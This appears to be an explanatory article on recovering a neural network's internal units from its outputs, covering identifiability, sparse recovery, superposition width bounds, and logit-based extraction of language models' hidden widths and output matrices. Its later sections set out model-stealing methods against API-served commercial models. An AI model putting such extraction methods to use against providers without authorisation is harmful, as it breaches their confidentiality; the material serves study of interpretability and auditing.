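# Recovering a neural network's internal units from a smaller set of outputs

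## What does it mean to recover internal units from outputs?

A neural network is a function built from many small computing units, with numerical settings that training adjusts. It passes a list of input numbers through layers of these units and usually returns a much shorter list. For example, a network that classifies the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard set of small test images, takes 784 pixel values and returns ten scores, one for each digit. Users ordinarily see only the outputs. Recovering the internal units means working backwards from those outputs, perhaps with a partial view of the inside, to the quantities the network computed along the way and how each contributed to the result.

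A neural network's basic unit is the neuron, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, adds a constant called its bias, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019), which studies how an outsider can copy a model by querying it, writes a layer as g(Aa + B), where a is the list of incoming numbers, A holds the weights, B holds the biases and g is the nonlinear function. The value a neuron takes on a particular input is its activation, which changes from input to input even though the weights stay fixed after training.

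An output is any number the network returns. In a classifier, the last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Language models do the same, with one logit for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one).

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this sentence is in French". Researchers usually model it as a direction in a layer's activations, meaning a weighted combination of neurons. Many neurons respond to things that look unrelated, which makes it harder to explain a network neuron by neuron. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that is active for pictures of cats and for pictures of cars. An influential explanation is superposition, in which a layer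 represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little. A layer of n neurons has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. The overlaps cause interference, which the network can tolerate when only a few features are present at a time.

Researchers disagree about how much neurons in real networks mix concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata blames the mixed neurons of one well-studied image model on flaws in its architecture and on weak tools, though he calls this a working hypothesis. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), who work with him at the interpretability company Goodfire, report in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that most neurons in the language model they examined have either one role or one role that dominates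 causally. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found neurons contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. As Cammarata says, such percentages depend on the threshold for ignoring weak activations and on what counts as one concept. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind worries that understanding some of what a neuron does will not guarantee a complete picture. The neutral word "unit" is therefore useful because it covers any internal quantity one may want to recover, whether a neuron or a feature spread over several neurons.

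### One output, many possible insides

A network small enough to check by hand makes the problem concrete. Network A has two inputs, three hidden neurons (hidden because they sit between input and output) and one output:

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1) + 2 ReLU(x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

At the input (2, 1) the hidden neurons take the values 2, 1 and 2, and the output is 2 + 2·1 − 2 = 2. Now take an observer who sees only that final 2. Suppose, generously, that this observer already knows the outgoing weights 1, 2 and −1. The three hidden values a, b and c must then satisfy

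a + 2b − c = 2

and that is all the observer has. The true values (2, 1, 2) solve the equation, but so do (2, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (4, 0, 2) and (0, 3, 4). Three unknowns and one equation leave a two-dimensional sheet of solutions, and nothing about the number 2 marks the right point on it. An extra assumption can help, for instance that only a few neurons are active, which is the idea behind sparse recovery. Here it would mislead: the solutions with the fewest active neurons are (2, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and both are wrong.

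Observing more inputs helps because the same fixed weights produce the hidden values on all of them. Network A has twelve settings: two incoming weights, a bias and an outgoing weight for each of its three hidden neurons. Anyone who knows these twelve numbers can compute every hidden value on every input. N inputs therefore give N equations in twelve unknowns, however large N becomes. If the hidden values could vary independently, each input would add one equation and three unknowns, giving N equations for 3N hidden values.

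Two rival networks compute ReLU(x1) and 2 ReLU(x2). Both return 2 at the input (2, 1), so the first observation cannot distinguish either from network A. At (2, 0), network A returns 2 + 0 − 1 = 1, while the rivals return 2 and 0, so this second input rules out both. With x2 held at 0, network A returns 0, 0.5, 1, 1 and 1 as x1 takes the values 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 3. The output rises and then goes flat at x1 = 1. A ReLU network's output can change slope only where some neuron switches on or off, so the observer has located a hidden neuron's switching point from outputs alone.

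Comparing the number of equations with the number of unknowns does not by itself show whether the observer can recover the units. The equations are nonlinear and may have several solutions, and some inputs add almost no information. Network A returns 0 whenever both inputs are negative, so the observer would learn little more from a million such inputs than from a handful.

Another ambiguity remains even when the output is known for every input. Doubling the third neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weight changes its term to −½ ReLU(2x1 + 2x2 − 2), which equals the old term everywhere. The network's output is therefore unchanged, but the neuron's activation at (2, 1) goes from 2 to 4. Renumbering the three neurons also leaves every output unchanged. A change to the internal units that preserves every output is called a symmetry.

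A quantity is identifiable when the observations fix it uniquely under stated assumptions, apart from listed symmetries. For example, let θ be the full list of a network's weights and biases. Then θ is identifiable from the outputs on a set of inputs if one of the listed symmetries turns θ′ into θ whenever θ′ is another list that satisfies the assumptions and gives the same outputs on those inputs. A claim of identifiability is incomplete unless it names the observations, the assumptions and the symmetries. The choice of quantity also matters, because a symmetry can change some quantities and not others. Rescaling changes the third neuron's activation, but not the −2 that the neuron adds to the output at (2, 1) or the line x1 + x2 = 1 at which it switches on.

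### Kinds of access

So far the observer has had only outputs. Investigators often have more access than that, and the kinds of access can be roughly ordered, as network A can illustrate.

| Access | What it provides in network A |
|---|---|
| Outputs on given inputs | Pairs that someone else selected, such as (2, 1) → 2 |
| Outputs on chosen inputs | The freedom to try (2, 0) next, because it separates the rivals |
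| Recordings of some neurons | The first neuron's value, 2, with the other two out of sight |
| Readings of all activations | All three hidden values, 2, 1 and 2 |
| Interventions | The third neuron forced to 0 at (2, 1), which raises the output from 2 to 4 |
| The weights themselves | All twelve settings, and so everything above on any input |

Being able to choose the inputs helps more than it might seem. In *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, Rolnick and Körding (2019) note that inferring a network from inputs drawn in advance is hard in general, and that positive results exist only for one or two layers and particular input distributions. With freely chosen inputs, they could recover networks by searching for bends like the one at x1 = 1. The levels of access are only roughly ordered, because one level does not always include another. For example, an experimenter may be able to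 silence a neuron without knowing any weight.

AI auditors use a coarser scale. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access (send inputs, see outputs), grey-box access (a limited view of internals) and white-box access (activations, gradients and the ability to retrain the model). According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most current third-party evaluations have only black-box access. Research on copying models can draw these lines differently. Charnock and colleagues count the log-probabilities of outputs as grey-box information, whereas Jagielski and colleagues treat probabilities and logits as part of what an ordinary query returns. A result that requires "only input-output access" may therefore rely on information that an outside auditor with black-box access doesn't get.

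### Three things one might recover

"Recovering the network" can mean three different achievements, and evidence for one of them is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

The least demanding kind of recovery is a copy of the network's function. Jagielski and colleagues call a copy functionally equivalent when it gives the same output as the original on every possible input. They also define two weaker goals. A copy has high fidelity if it usually assigns the same label as the original, mistakes included, on inputs from some chosen distribution, and it has high task accuracy if it gets the right answers. A copy that meets a weaker goal can be quite different inside. For example, if x1 and x2 are only ever 0 or 1, network A returns the larger of x1 and 2·x2. A program that compares those two numbers and returns the larger would match network A on all of these inputs without containing anything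 like the third neuron.

A second target is the actual neurons and weights. Input-output data can never determine these exactly for a ReLU network, because of the symmetries. At most, the data can identify the family of networks that behave identically. Sometimes that family is small. Rolnick and Körding prove that, under conditions on how the neurons' switching boundaries meet, outputs on chosen inputs determine a deep ReLU network up to renumbering and rescaling of its neurons.

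Most people want interpretability to reach the third target, a correct account of which concept drives which output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. This definition tests whether an account is useful but doesn't specify what form it should take. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) states that the field has no precise notion of a valid interpretation.

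Knowing every weight is enough for the second target but not the third, as Network A shows. Suppose x1 and x2 record whether two words occur in a text, 1 for yes and 0 for no. The third neuron then takes the value 1 when both words occur and 0 otherwise, so "detects the two words together" describes it exactly. Now let x1 and x2 count occurrences instead. A text with three instances of the first word and none of the second gives the input (3, 0), and the neuron takes the value 2. The weights haven't changed, but the description is now false. Whether it is correct depends on which inputs the network receives and what they represent, and we can't determine either from the twelve numbers.

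In large networks, it is also hard to decide what the parts are. Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into breaking the network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing those descriptions, so this difficulty arises at the first step. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) acknowledges that it is not obvious how best to decompose a network. Many methods replace the network's layers with a simpler function, which makes it hard to relate the resulting description to the network's own weights.

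In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether complete data leads to understanding, using a machine whose workings are explained in textbooks. They took the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I, with a full wiring diagram of its 3,510 transistors and a simulation that gave the state of every wire while the chip ran three video games. Then they applied the standard analyses of neuroscience. When they removed transistors one at a time, 1,565 removals had no effect and 1,560 stopped all three games. Some removals stopped a single game because the transistors belonged to simple circuits, such as adders, that one game needed and another did not. It would therefore be a mistake to call any of them Donkey Kong transistors. The experiment tested particular methods, and Jonas and Kording grant that a chip repeating one operation would have given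 more meaningful results. It shows that complete data and unlimited interventions do not produce a correct account on their own, but not that such an account is out of reach.

### Why the question matters

Sharkey and colleagues point out that developers of AI systems design the training process but in almost all cases don't understand the mechanisms it produces. Developers can test behaviour, but only on the inputs they think to try. They can also check the reasoning that modern language models write out before they answer, but Anthropic's researchers expect this to become less reliable. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that a recent model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without putting the reasoning into words. The researchers are therefore interested in reading activations directly. They have also moved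 away from trying to fully understand a network's mechanisms and towards narrower questions with a near-term use in safety. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. For many of these narrower purposes, an account of a few units may be enough if it is correct.

Some people have less benign reasons to recover a model's internal units. A company that sells access to a model usually wants to keep its internals private, but a competitor or an attacker can learn from the outputs whatever an auditor can.

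Neuroscientists faced this problem first, and they have less access to the network they study. In the primary visual cortex, they can record the output of some neurons, such as complex cells, but not of others, such as simple cells, and must infer the connections between them. Rolnick and Körding give this as one reason to study recovery in artificial networks. Recording more cells does not remove the difficulty of identifying concepts. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work on human vision in which experimenters could decode an object's category from activity across broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predicted how the person categorised it.

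## When can a few measurements fix many unit values?

The observer of network A had one equation, a + 2b − c = 2, for three hidden values. The same difficulty arises whenever we have only a few weighted sums of many unit values. Let h be the list of values that m units take on one input, and let y be a list of d measurements, each a weighted sum of those values. If W is the table of weights, with d rows and m columns, then y = Wh. Column i of W lists what unit i adds to each measurement when its value is 1. For network A, d is 1, m is 3 and W is the single row (1, 2, −1).

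Superposition also has this form if each feature adds its own direction to a layer's activations. The units are then the features, the measurements are the activations of the layer's d neurons, and the columns of W are the feature directions. Suppose d is smaller than m, and the observer knows W and wants to find h. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) point out in *From superposition to sparse codes* that knowing W is unrealistic for a real network, where researchers also have to learn it from data.

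### The null space

Adding a vector v to the unit values h leaves every measurement in y unchanged if Wv = 0, because then W(h + v) = Wh. These vectors form the null space of W, and any two lists of unit values that fit the same y differ by one of them. In network A, going from the true values (2, 1, 2) to the false solution (2, 0, 0) adds (0, −1, −2), which changes the output by 0 − 2 + 2 = 0.

The null space has at least m − d dimensions. With 1,000 measurements of 1,000,000 units, the unit values can change in at least 999,000 independent ways without affecting y, and measuring y more precisely doesn't remove any of them. Without further assumptions, y fixes only the weighted sums of unit values whose weights are linear combinations of the rows of W. It therefore fixes a single unit's value only if that unit's entry is zero in every null vector.

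### What sparsity adds

Now suppose the observer also knows that h is k-sparse, meaning that at most k units are active. If two different k-sparse lists give the same y, their difference is a null vector with at most 2k nonzero entries. Such a vector exists only if some 2k columns of W are linearly dependent, so that one of them is a weighted sum of the others. Conversely, we can split the nonzero entries of any such null vector into two halves and reverse the signs of one half to get two different k-sparse lists with the same measurements. So y determines a k-sparse h uniquely exactly when every 2k columns of W are linearly independent.

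Kutyniok's *Theory and Applications of Compressed Sensing* (2012) states the condition in terms of the spark of W, the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. The spark is at most d + 1, so uniqueness requires at least 2k measurements.

Take two measurements of three units, with columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). No column is a multiple of another, so 1-sparse values are unique. All three together are dependent, because the first two add up to the third, and the null space consists of the multiples of (1, 1, −1). If y = (2, 2), every solution has the form

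h = (t, t, 2 − t)

for some number t. Setting t = 0 gives (0, 0, 2), the only solution with one active unit. But t = 2 gives (2, 2, 0), which fits just as well once two units may be active. Nothing in y favours either. An observer who prefers (0, 0, 2) is relying on the assumption of sparsity, which can be false, as it was for network A.

### Basis pursuit

Even when the sparsest solution is the right one, finding it by trial is impractical for large m. There are about 3 × 10^53 ways to choose 10 active units from 1,000,000, and the general search problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method for all cases. Basis pursuit instead chooses the solution of y = Wh with the smallest sum of absolute values, |h1| + … + |hm|. This is a linear program, which standard software can solve quickly.

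In the example, the sum of absolute values is 2|t| + |2 − t|. Its minimum is 2, reached only at t = 0, so basis pursuit returns (0, 0, 2). Minimising the sum of squares instead would give t = 2/3 and the answer (2/3, 2/3, 4/3), with all three units active.

Basis pursuit would also return (0, 0, 2) if the true values were (2, 2, 0). *Joint-sparse recovery from multiple measurements* (2009) gives an exact test for when this kind of error can happen, due to Donoho and Elad and to Gribonval and Nielsen. For a given set S of units, basis pursuit recovers all values whose active units lie in S if and only if every nonzero null vector has a smaller sum of absolute values inside S than outside it. This condition is sufficient because adding a null vector to the true values h raises the sum of absolute values outside S by the null vector's full sum there, and lowers the sum inside S by at most the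 null vector's sum there. Every other set of values that fits the measurements therefore has a larger total than h.

For the null vector (1, 1, −1), the absolute values sum to 1 on any single unit and 2 on the other two, so every single unit passes the test. Any pair fails, because the sum is 2 on the pair and 1 on the remaining unit. When a pair fails, basis pursuit gets some values on that pair wrong but can still recover others, such as (2, −2, 0). A matrix that passes the test for every set of k units has the null space property of order k, and *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) proves that this property is necessary and sufficient for basis pursuit to recover every k-sparse list.

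The null space property is stricter than uniqueness. If we shrink the third column of the example to (0.2, 0.2), any two columns are still independent, so 1-sparse values are still unique. But if the true values are (0, 0, 2), then y = (0.4, 0.4), and basis pursuit returns (0.4, 0.4, 0) because its values sum to 0.8 rather than 2. Rescaling a unit can therefore change basis pursuit's answer, whereas rescaling a neuron did not change network A's outputs. Theoretical work usually avoids this problem by giving all columns the same or nearly the same length.

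### How many measurements are enough?

The central result of compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse values from few measurements, is that a width d of order

k log(m/k)

is enough for basis pursuit to recover every k-sparse list exactly. "Of order" means up to a constant factor. The width is nearly proportional to the number of active units and depends only weakly on the number of candidates.

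The result needs a suitable W, and matrices with independent random entries are suitable with high probability. Kutyniok recommends them when W can be chosen freely. A common sufficient condition is restricted isometry, which means that W roughly preserves the length of every 2k-sparse vector and so keeps all such vectors well away from the null space. Vompa (2026) reports in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* that it is enough for the squared length to change by a fraction smaller than √2 − 1, about 41%. Recovery is then also stable, so a little noise in y causes only a little error in h. This stability helps explain why the width is larger than the 2k measurements that uniqueness requires.

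A trained network's feature directions are not a randomly drawn matrix. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note that anyone applying the guarantee to a trained network has to check for the property it needs, restricted isometry. *What is the Largest Sparsity Pattern that Can Be Recovered* (2019) points out that this property is sufficient but not necessary, so a matrix that lacks it may still work.

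### Reading the units with fixed weights

Basis pursuit solves a new optimisation problem for each input, whereas a neuron in the next layer only takes one weighted sum of y, with the same weights for all inputs. A network might therefore store features that an outside investigator can recover but that the next layer can't easily extract.

In the three-unit example, no fixed weighted sum of the two measurements can isolate unit 3. Unit 1 contributes only to the first measurement, so avoiding its interference means giving that measurement a weight of zero. Avoiding interference from unit 2 means giving the second measurement a weight of zero too, but then the sum doesn't include unit 3 either. When unit 3 is the only active unit, basis pursuit still recovers it exactly.

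Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, ask what width is needed if every unit has its own fixed readout and every reading must be within ε of the true value. They require this for all k-sparse h with values between −1 and 1. If bi is the list of weights in the readout for unit i, and wj is column j of W, then the reading is

(bi · wi) hi + Σ (bi · wj) hj, with the sum over all j other than i.

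The first term is the signal and the rest is interference. Suppose bi · wi is 1 and each of the other products, or overlaps, has magnitude 0.05. Another active unit then shifts the reading by at most 0.05. Ten such units can shift it by 0.5 if their contributions have the same sign, making an inactive unit appear half active. The total interference always stays below ε if each overlap is smaller than ε/k in magnitude.

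Random directions in d dimensions have overlaps of roughly 1/√d, so halving the permitted overlap requires four times the width d. Allowing k active units requires overlaps about k times smaller, and therefore about k² times the width. Keeping the overlaps small for all pairs of m units adds a factor of log m. So Garg and colleagues find that, for a fixed ε, a width of order k² log m is sufficient.

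The readout weights need not equal the unit's own column, and choosing them separately can remove interference. The columns (1, 0) and (1, 1) overlap, for example, but the weights (1, −1) and (0, 1) read both units perfectly. Even with this freedom, Garg and colleagues prove that the width d must be at least of order (k²/log k) log(m/k), so it must still grow nearly as the square of k. They put all the products bi · wj into an m × m table, whose rank, the number of its linearly independent rows, is at most d. By a theorem of Alon, a table with ones on its diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have high rank. If d is too small, every moderately large group of units must therefore contain a pair with a sizeable overlap. Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, then implies that some readout has sizeable overlaps with at least 2k units. At least k of these overlaps have the same sign,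 so activating those k units together pushes the reading too far from its correct value.

Adding a bias and a ReLU after the weighted sum doesn't improve the order of the bound. Garg and colleagues prove this for units that are on or off, when the readout must classify every k-sparse input correctly and k is below √m.

For k = 10 and m = 1,000,000, with natural logarithms and constants omitted, k log(m/k) is about 115, k² log m is about 1,382, and the lower bound for fixed readouts is 500. The omitted constants may be large and may differ between the formulas, so these figures are not actual widths, and how they grow is more informative. Doubling k to 20 raises k log(m/k), the compressed-sensing figure, to about 216 and quadruples k² log m to about 5,526. Both formulas depend on m only through a logarithm, so for a fixed k even fixed readouts allow the number of features to grow exponentially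 with width.

### Allowing rare failures

The quadratic bound comes from inputs on which all the interference terms have the same sign. Such inputs exist, but a network may almost never receive them. If the k terms have random signs, they partly cancel, and their total is typically about √(k/d) instead of k/√d. Keeping √(k/d) below a fixed tolerance requires a width d proportional to k, not k².

Vompa turns this into a guarantee. The columns of W are independent random directions of length 1, the readout for each unit uses that unit's own column, and the active units are fixed in advance, without regard to the directions. If there is no noise, all m readings are within ε of the true values with probability at least 1 − δ when

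d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ).

This is of order k log m, or about 138 in the comparison above. Including the explicit constants makes the comparison fairer. For k = 10, m = 1,000,000, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 1,500 dimensions. The construction by Garg and colleagues uses about 26,000, with the same tolerance and the same 1% chance that the random directions turn out badly. Both widths are sufficient, but smaller ones might also work.

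The saving comes with a weaker guarantee. Garg and colleagues' directions, once drawn successfully, work for every set of 10 active units. Vompa's guarantee covers any one set chosen before the directions are drawn, and the same directions may fail on others.

| Guarantee | Order of width | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis pursuit, every k-sparse input | k log(m/k) | 115 | 216 |
| Fixed readouts, every k-sparse input: necessary | (k²/log k) log(m/k) | 500 | 1,445 |
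| Fixed readouts, every k-sparse input: sufficient | k² log m | 1,382 | 5,526 |
| Fixed readouts, one given active set, rare failures | k log m | 138 | 276 |

(All rows use m = 1,000,000 and omit constants.)

Vompa also simulated random directions, with 2 to 24 active units out of up to 4,096, widths from 64 to 512, and 40,000 trials for each combination of settings. A Gaussian approximation, more precise than the formula above, predicted the failure rate more closely as failures became rarer, down to rates of about 0.25%. These results are good evidence for the mathematics but weak evidence about trained networks, whose directions may not be random. Vompa calls the connection to language models speculative.

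The required width also depends on whether failures are measured by their average number or by the probability that any occur. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies a more demanding task, in which a layer must compute, for every pair of on/off units, whether both are on. For each pair, the layer adds the readings of the two units and compares the total with a threshold. With the threshold halfway between the totals for one active unit and two, the average number of errors vanishes above a width of 16 k log m, but a width above 8 k log m is enough for every result to be correct with high probability. With the best threshold, these widths fall to 4 k log m and 2 k log m. The constants hold for large k when log k is much smaller than log m. Making the average vanish takes more width because each unit belongs to many pairs, so one badly misread unit on a rare input can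 cause many errors at once.

### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through an example with two units, each independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A single measurement records their difference, y = h1 − h2. The two columns, 1 and −1, are dependent, so the uniqueness condition above fails even for k = 1. For example, y = 1 could come from h1 = 1 with h2 = 0, or from h1 = 0 with h2 = −1. But the observer knows that values are never negative, which rules out the second possibility.

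Take ReLU(y) as the reading of h1 and ReLU(−y) as the reading of h2. If neither unit is active, or only one is, both readings are correct. If both are active, then y = 0 and both readings are wrong. This happens with probability p². (The readout is in fact basis pursuit restricted to non-negative values, since it explains y with as little total activity as possible.)

To score the readings, Shi and colleagues use R², which is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the unit's variance. It is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for always guessing the average. The error is p² and the variance is p(1 − p), so

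R² = 1 − p/(1 − p).

At p = 0.1 this is about 0.89, at p = 0.01 about 0.99, and it approaches 1 as activity becomes rarer.

A linear readout does much worse. Its best estimate of h1 is p + y/2, which is off by about a half whenever exactly one unit is active. This happens less often as p falls, but R² measures the error relative to the variance of h1, which also falls. The two effects cancel exactly, so R² is 1/2 for every p. A linear readout can therefore score low even when a nonlinear one recovers h1 almost perfectly, which matters for interpreting linear probes trained on real activations.

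This is consistent with Garg and colleagues' finding that a ReLU doesn't improve the order of the bound. They require correct classification on every permitted input, including those with several active units, whereas inputs that almost never occur have little effect on R².

### Three directions at 120 degrees

The other case has three units and two measurements. The columns of W have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart, so each pair has an overlap of −1/2. If only unit 1 is active, with value t > 0, the readouts along the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2. A ReLU sets the negative readouts to zero, which gives the correct unit values, (t, 0, 0).

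When two of the three units are active at the same value t, the readings after the ReLU are t/2, t/2 and 0, which are nonzero for the right units but half the true values. Basis pursuit restricted to non-negative values recovers the true values whenever at least one unit is inactive. The three columns add up to zero, so the null space consists of the multiples of (1, 1, 1), and any two solutions differ by the same amount in all three values. Basis pursuit picks the solution with the smallest sum, which is the one whose smallest value is zero.

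If all three units are active at the same value, however, y = (0, 0), just as when all three are inactive. Shi and colleagues point out that no decoder can tell these two inputs apart, since both produce the same measurements. The shared value can be any size, so the error can be arbitrarily large. Likewise, (5, 4, 3) and (2, 1, 0) produce the same y. The three directions are as far apart as three directions in a plane can be, so wide spacing doesn't prevent different combinations of them from giving the same sum.

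## What do the output scores reveal about the last hidden layer?

The three directions at 120 degrees sometimes failed because three units shared two measurements. At the very end of a language model, the measurements outnumber the units. The last hidden layer holds a list g of h activations, and the model multiplies it by a matrix W with one row for each of the l tokens in its vocabulary:

z = Wg

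Here z is the list of logits, and h is now a number, the width of the layer. Each logit is a measurement of the same h neurons. LLaMA 7B, an open model, has 4,096 neurons in this layer and 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so there are nearly eight measurements per neuron. If the columns of W are linearly independent, any change to g changes the logits. An observer who knew W could then solve for every activation from a single list of logits, without assuming sparsity.

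If a classifier has ten classes and 512 neurons in its last hidden layer, its output weight matrix W has ten rows and a null space of at least 502 dimensions. Changes in the layer's activations within that null space don't affect the output scores.

The outside observer of a language model doesn't know W, however, and has to learn what it can from the logits.

### Counting the neurons

Suppose the observer collects the logits for n inputs and sets them side by side as the columns of a table Q. If H is the table of the corresponding hidden activations, with h rows and n columns, then

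Q = WH.

The rank of a product can't exceed the rank of either factor, and W has only h columns, so Q has rank at most h, however many inputs the observer adds. The rank equals h if W and H both have rank h. For H, this requires inputs whose hidden vectors span all h dimensions of the layer.

Suppose a model has three tokens and two neurons in its last hidden layer, and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The activations (1, 2) give the logits (1, 2, 3), and (3, 1) gives (3, 1, 4). A third input with activations (2, −1) gives (2, −1, 1), which is the second list minus the first. In every list the third logit is the sum of the other two, so all the lists lie in a plane, which has two dimensions because the layer has two neurons.

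Rounding errors keep exact relations like this one from holding in a real model, so researchers look at the singular values of Q instead. These measure how far the matrix's columns extend along a series of perpendicular directions, from largest to smallest. The first h values are substantial and the rest are close to zero, so the position of the drop gives the width.

Many services return log-probabilities, which differ from the logits by a constant added to every entry in the list. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, remove the constant by subtracting each list's average. This operation is linear, so the rank still can't exceed h.

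### The matrix, up to another matrix

The logits also reveal W up to an unknown linear transformation. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues prove that the singular value decomposition of Q yields WG for some invertible h × h matrix G.

Many other models produce the same logits as the two-neuron model. In one of them, the activations are (g1 + g2, g2) instead of (g1, g2), and the rows of the final matrix are (1, −1), (0, 1) and (1, 0). When the original activations are (1, 2), this model's are (3, 2), and its logits are 3 − 2 = 1, 2 and 3, the same as the original model's. The logits also match for every other input.

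The logits determine neither how active a neuron is nor how it affects the outputs. The first neuron has the same outgoing weights in both models, (1, 0, 1), but its activation is 1 in the original and 3 in the rival. The second neuron's activation is 2 in both models, but in the original it raises the second and third logits, while in the rival it lowers the first and raises the second.

Carlini and colleagues show that a real network could be such a rival, at least if we ignore normalisation for now. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, the last hidden vector is a sum of contributions from all the earlier layers. If we multiply every layer's output weights by an invertible matrix S and its input weights by the inverse of S, the two changes cancel everywhere inside the network, and a matching change to W preserves the logits. Network A had fewer symmetries because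 its ReLU acted on each neuron separately.

The output scores do reveal relations that don't depend on the choice of coordinates. In both small models, the third row of the matrix is the sum of the other two. If the hidden vector for one text lies halfway between those for two others, it does so in every rival too. As a practical example, Finlayson and colleagues point out that a token can never receive the highest score if its row of W lies inside the region spanned by weighted averages of other tokens' rows. An observer can find such tokens without knowing the true W.

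The ambiguity also affects sparse features less than it affects neurons. Suppose g = Df, where f is a sparse list of feature values and the columns of D are the feature directions. The rival activations are Sg = (SD)f, with the same f. Since S is invertible, SD and D have the same null space, so basis pursuit recovers f exactly under the same conditions with either matrix. The observer would still have to learn the columns of SD, and tolerance to noise could change.

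### Hidden sizes found in 2024

Carlini and colleagues tested the argument on six open models and, with OpenAI's permission, on five commercial ones. To score a recovered matrix, they multiplied it by the h × h matrix that brought it closest to the true W, then measured the remaining root-mean-square error.

| Model | True width | Width found | Error in W |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
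| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 | 6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| OpenAI ada | 1,024 | 1,024 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| OpenAI babbage | 2,048 | 2,048 | 7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| OpenAI babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1,536 | not attempted |

For comparison, the weights of a randomly initialised model have an error of about 2 × 10⁻². The other two commercial models were versions of gpt-3.5-turbo. OpenAI confirmed the widths found for both but asked the researchers not to publish them. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make this kind of recovery harder.

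The method missed GPT-2 Small's width because the model's final activations occupy only 757 directions at its default numerical precision. At higher precision all 768 appear, but about a dozen have very small singular values. The logits therefore show how many directions the layer detectably uses, which may be fewer than its number of neurons. A provider can also inflate this count. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide by appending faint random noise to its last hidden vector and adding columns to W to carry the noise into the logits.

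Finlayson and colleagues, working at the same time, found the exact widths of several Pythia models, which ranged from 512 to 1,024. They also collected nearly 6,000 outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo and found that the singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, since faulty outputs could only have raised the estimate and widths are traditionally powers of two. The first reason is sound, but the second is weak because babbage-002, GPT-2 and some LLaMA models have widths that are not powers of two. Their measurement supports an upper limit of about 4,650 much better than it supports 4,096.

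### What the final normalisation adds

Nearly all current language models normalise the last hidden vector before multiplying it by W. RMSNorm, a common method, rescales the vector to a fixed length and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant, which we can treat as part of W. The rescaled vectors g lie on a sphere, and a linear map turns a sphere into an ellipsoid, so the logits lie on an ellipsoid.

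This rules out most of the rivals. Suppose the activations in the two-neuron model always have length 1. The rival with activations (g1 + g2, g2) leaves (1, 0) unchanged but turns (0, 1) into (1, 1), whose length is √2. Its activations don't lie on a circle, so it can't end in the same kind of normalisation. The only rivals left are rotations and reflections, which preserve length. Turning the activations by 45 degrees, for example, gives ((g1 − g2)/√2, (g1 + g2)/√2), where each neuron still mixes both of the original ones equally.

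Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, sets out this argument in geometric terms, crediting the result itself to Carlini and colleagues. Let x be the coordinates of a list of logits within the h-dimensional space that the lists occupy. The ellipsoid, if centred at zero, has the equation

xᵀAx = 1

for some symmetric matrix A. Each list of logits gives one linear equation for the entries of A, so enough lists determine it. Writing A as MᵀM and inverting M then gives W up to a rotation or reflection. An unrestricted G has h² free numbers, whereas a rotation has h(h − 1)/2. For a width of 4,096, the number of undetermined quantities falls from about 16.8 million to 8.4 million.

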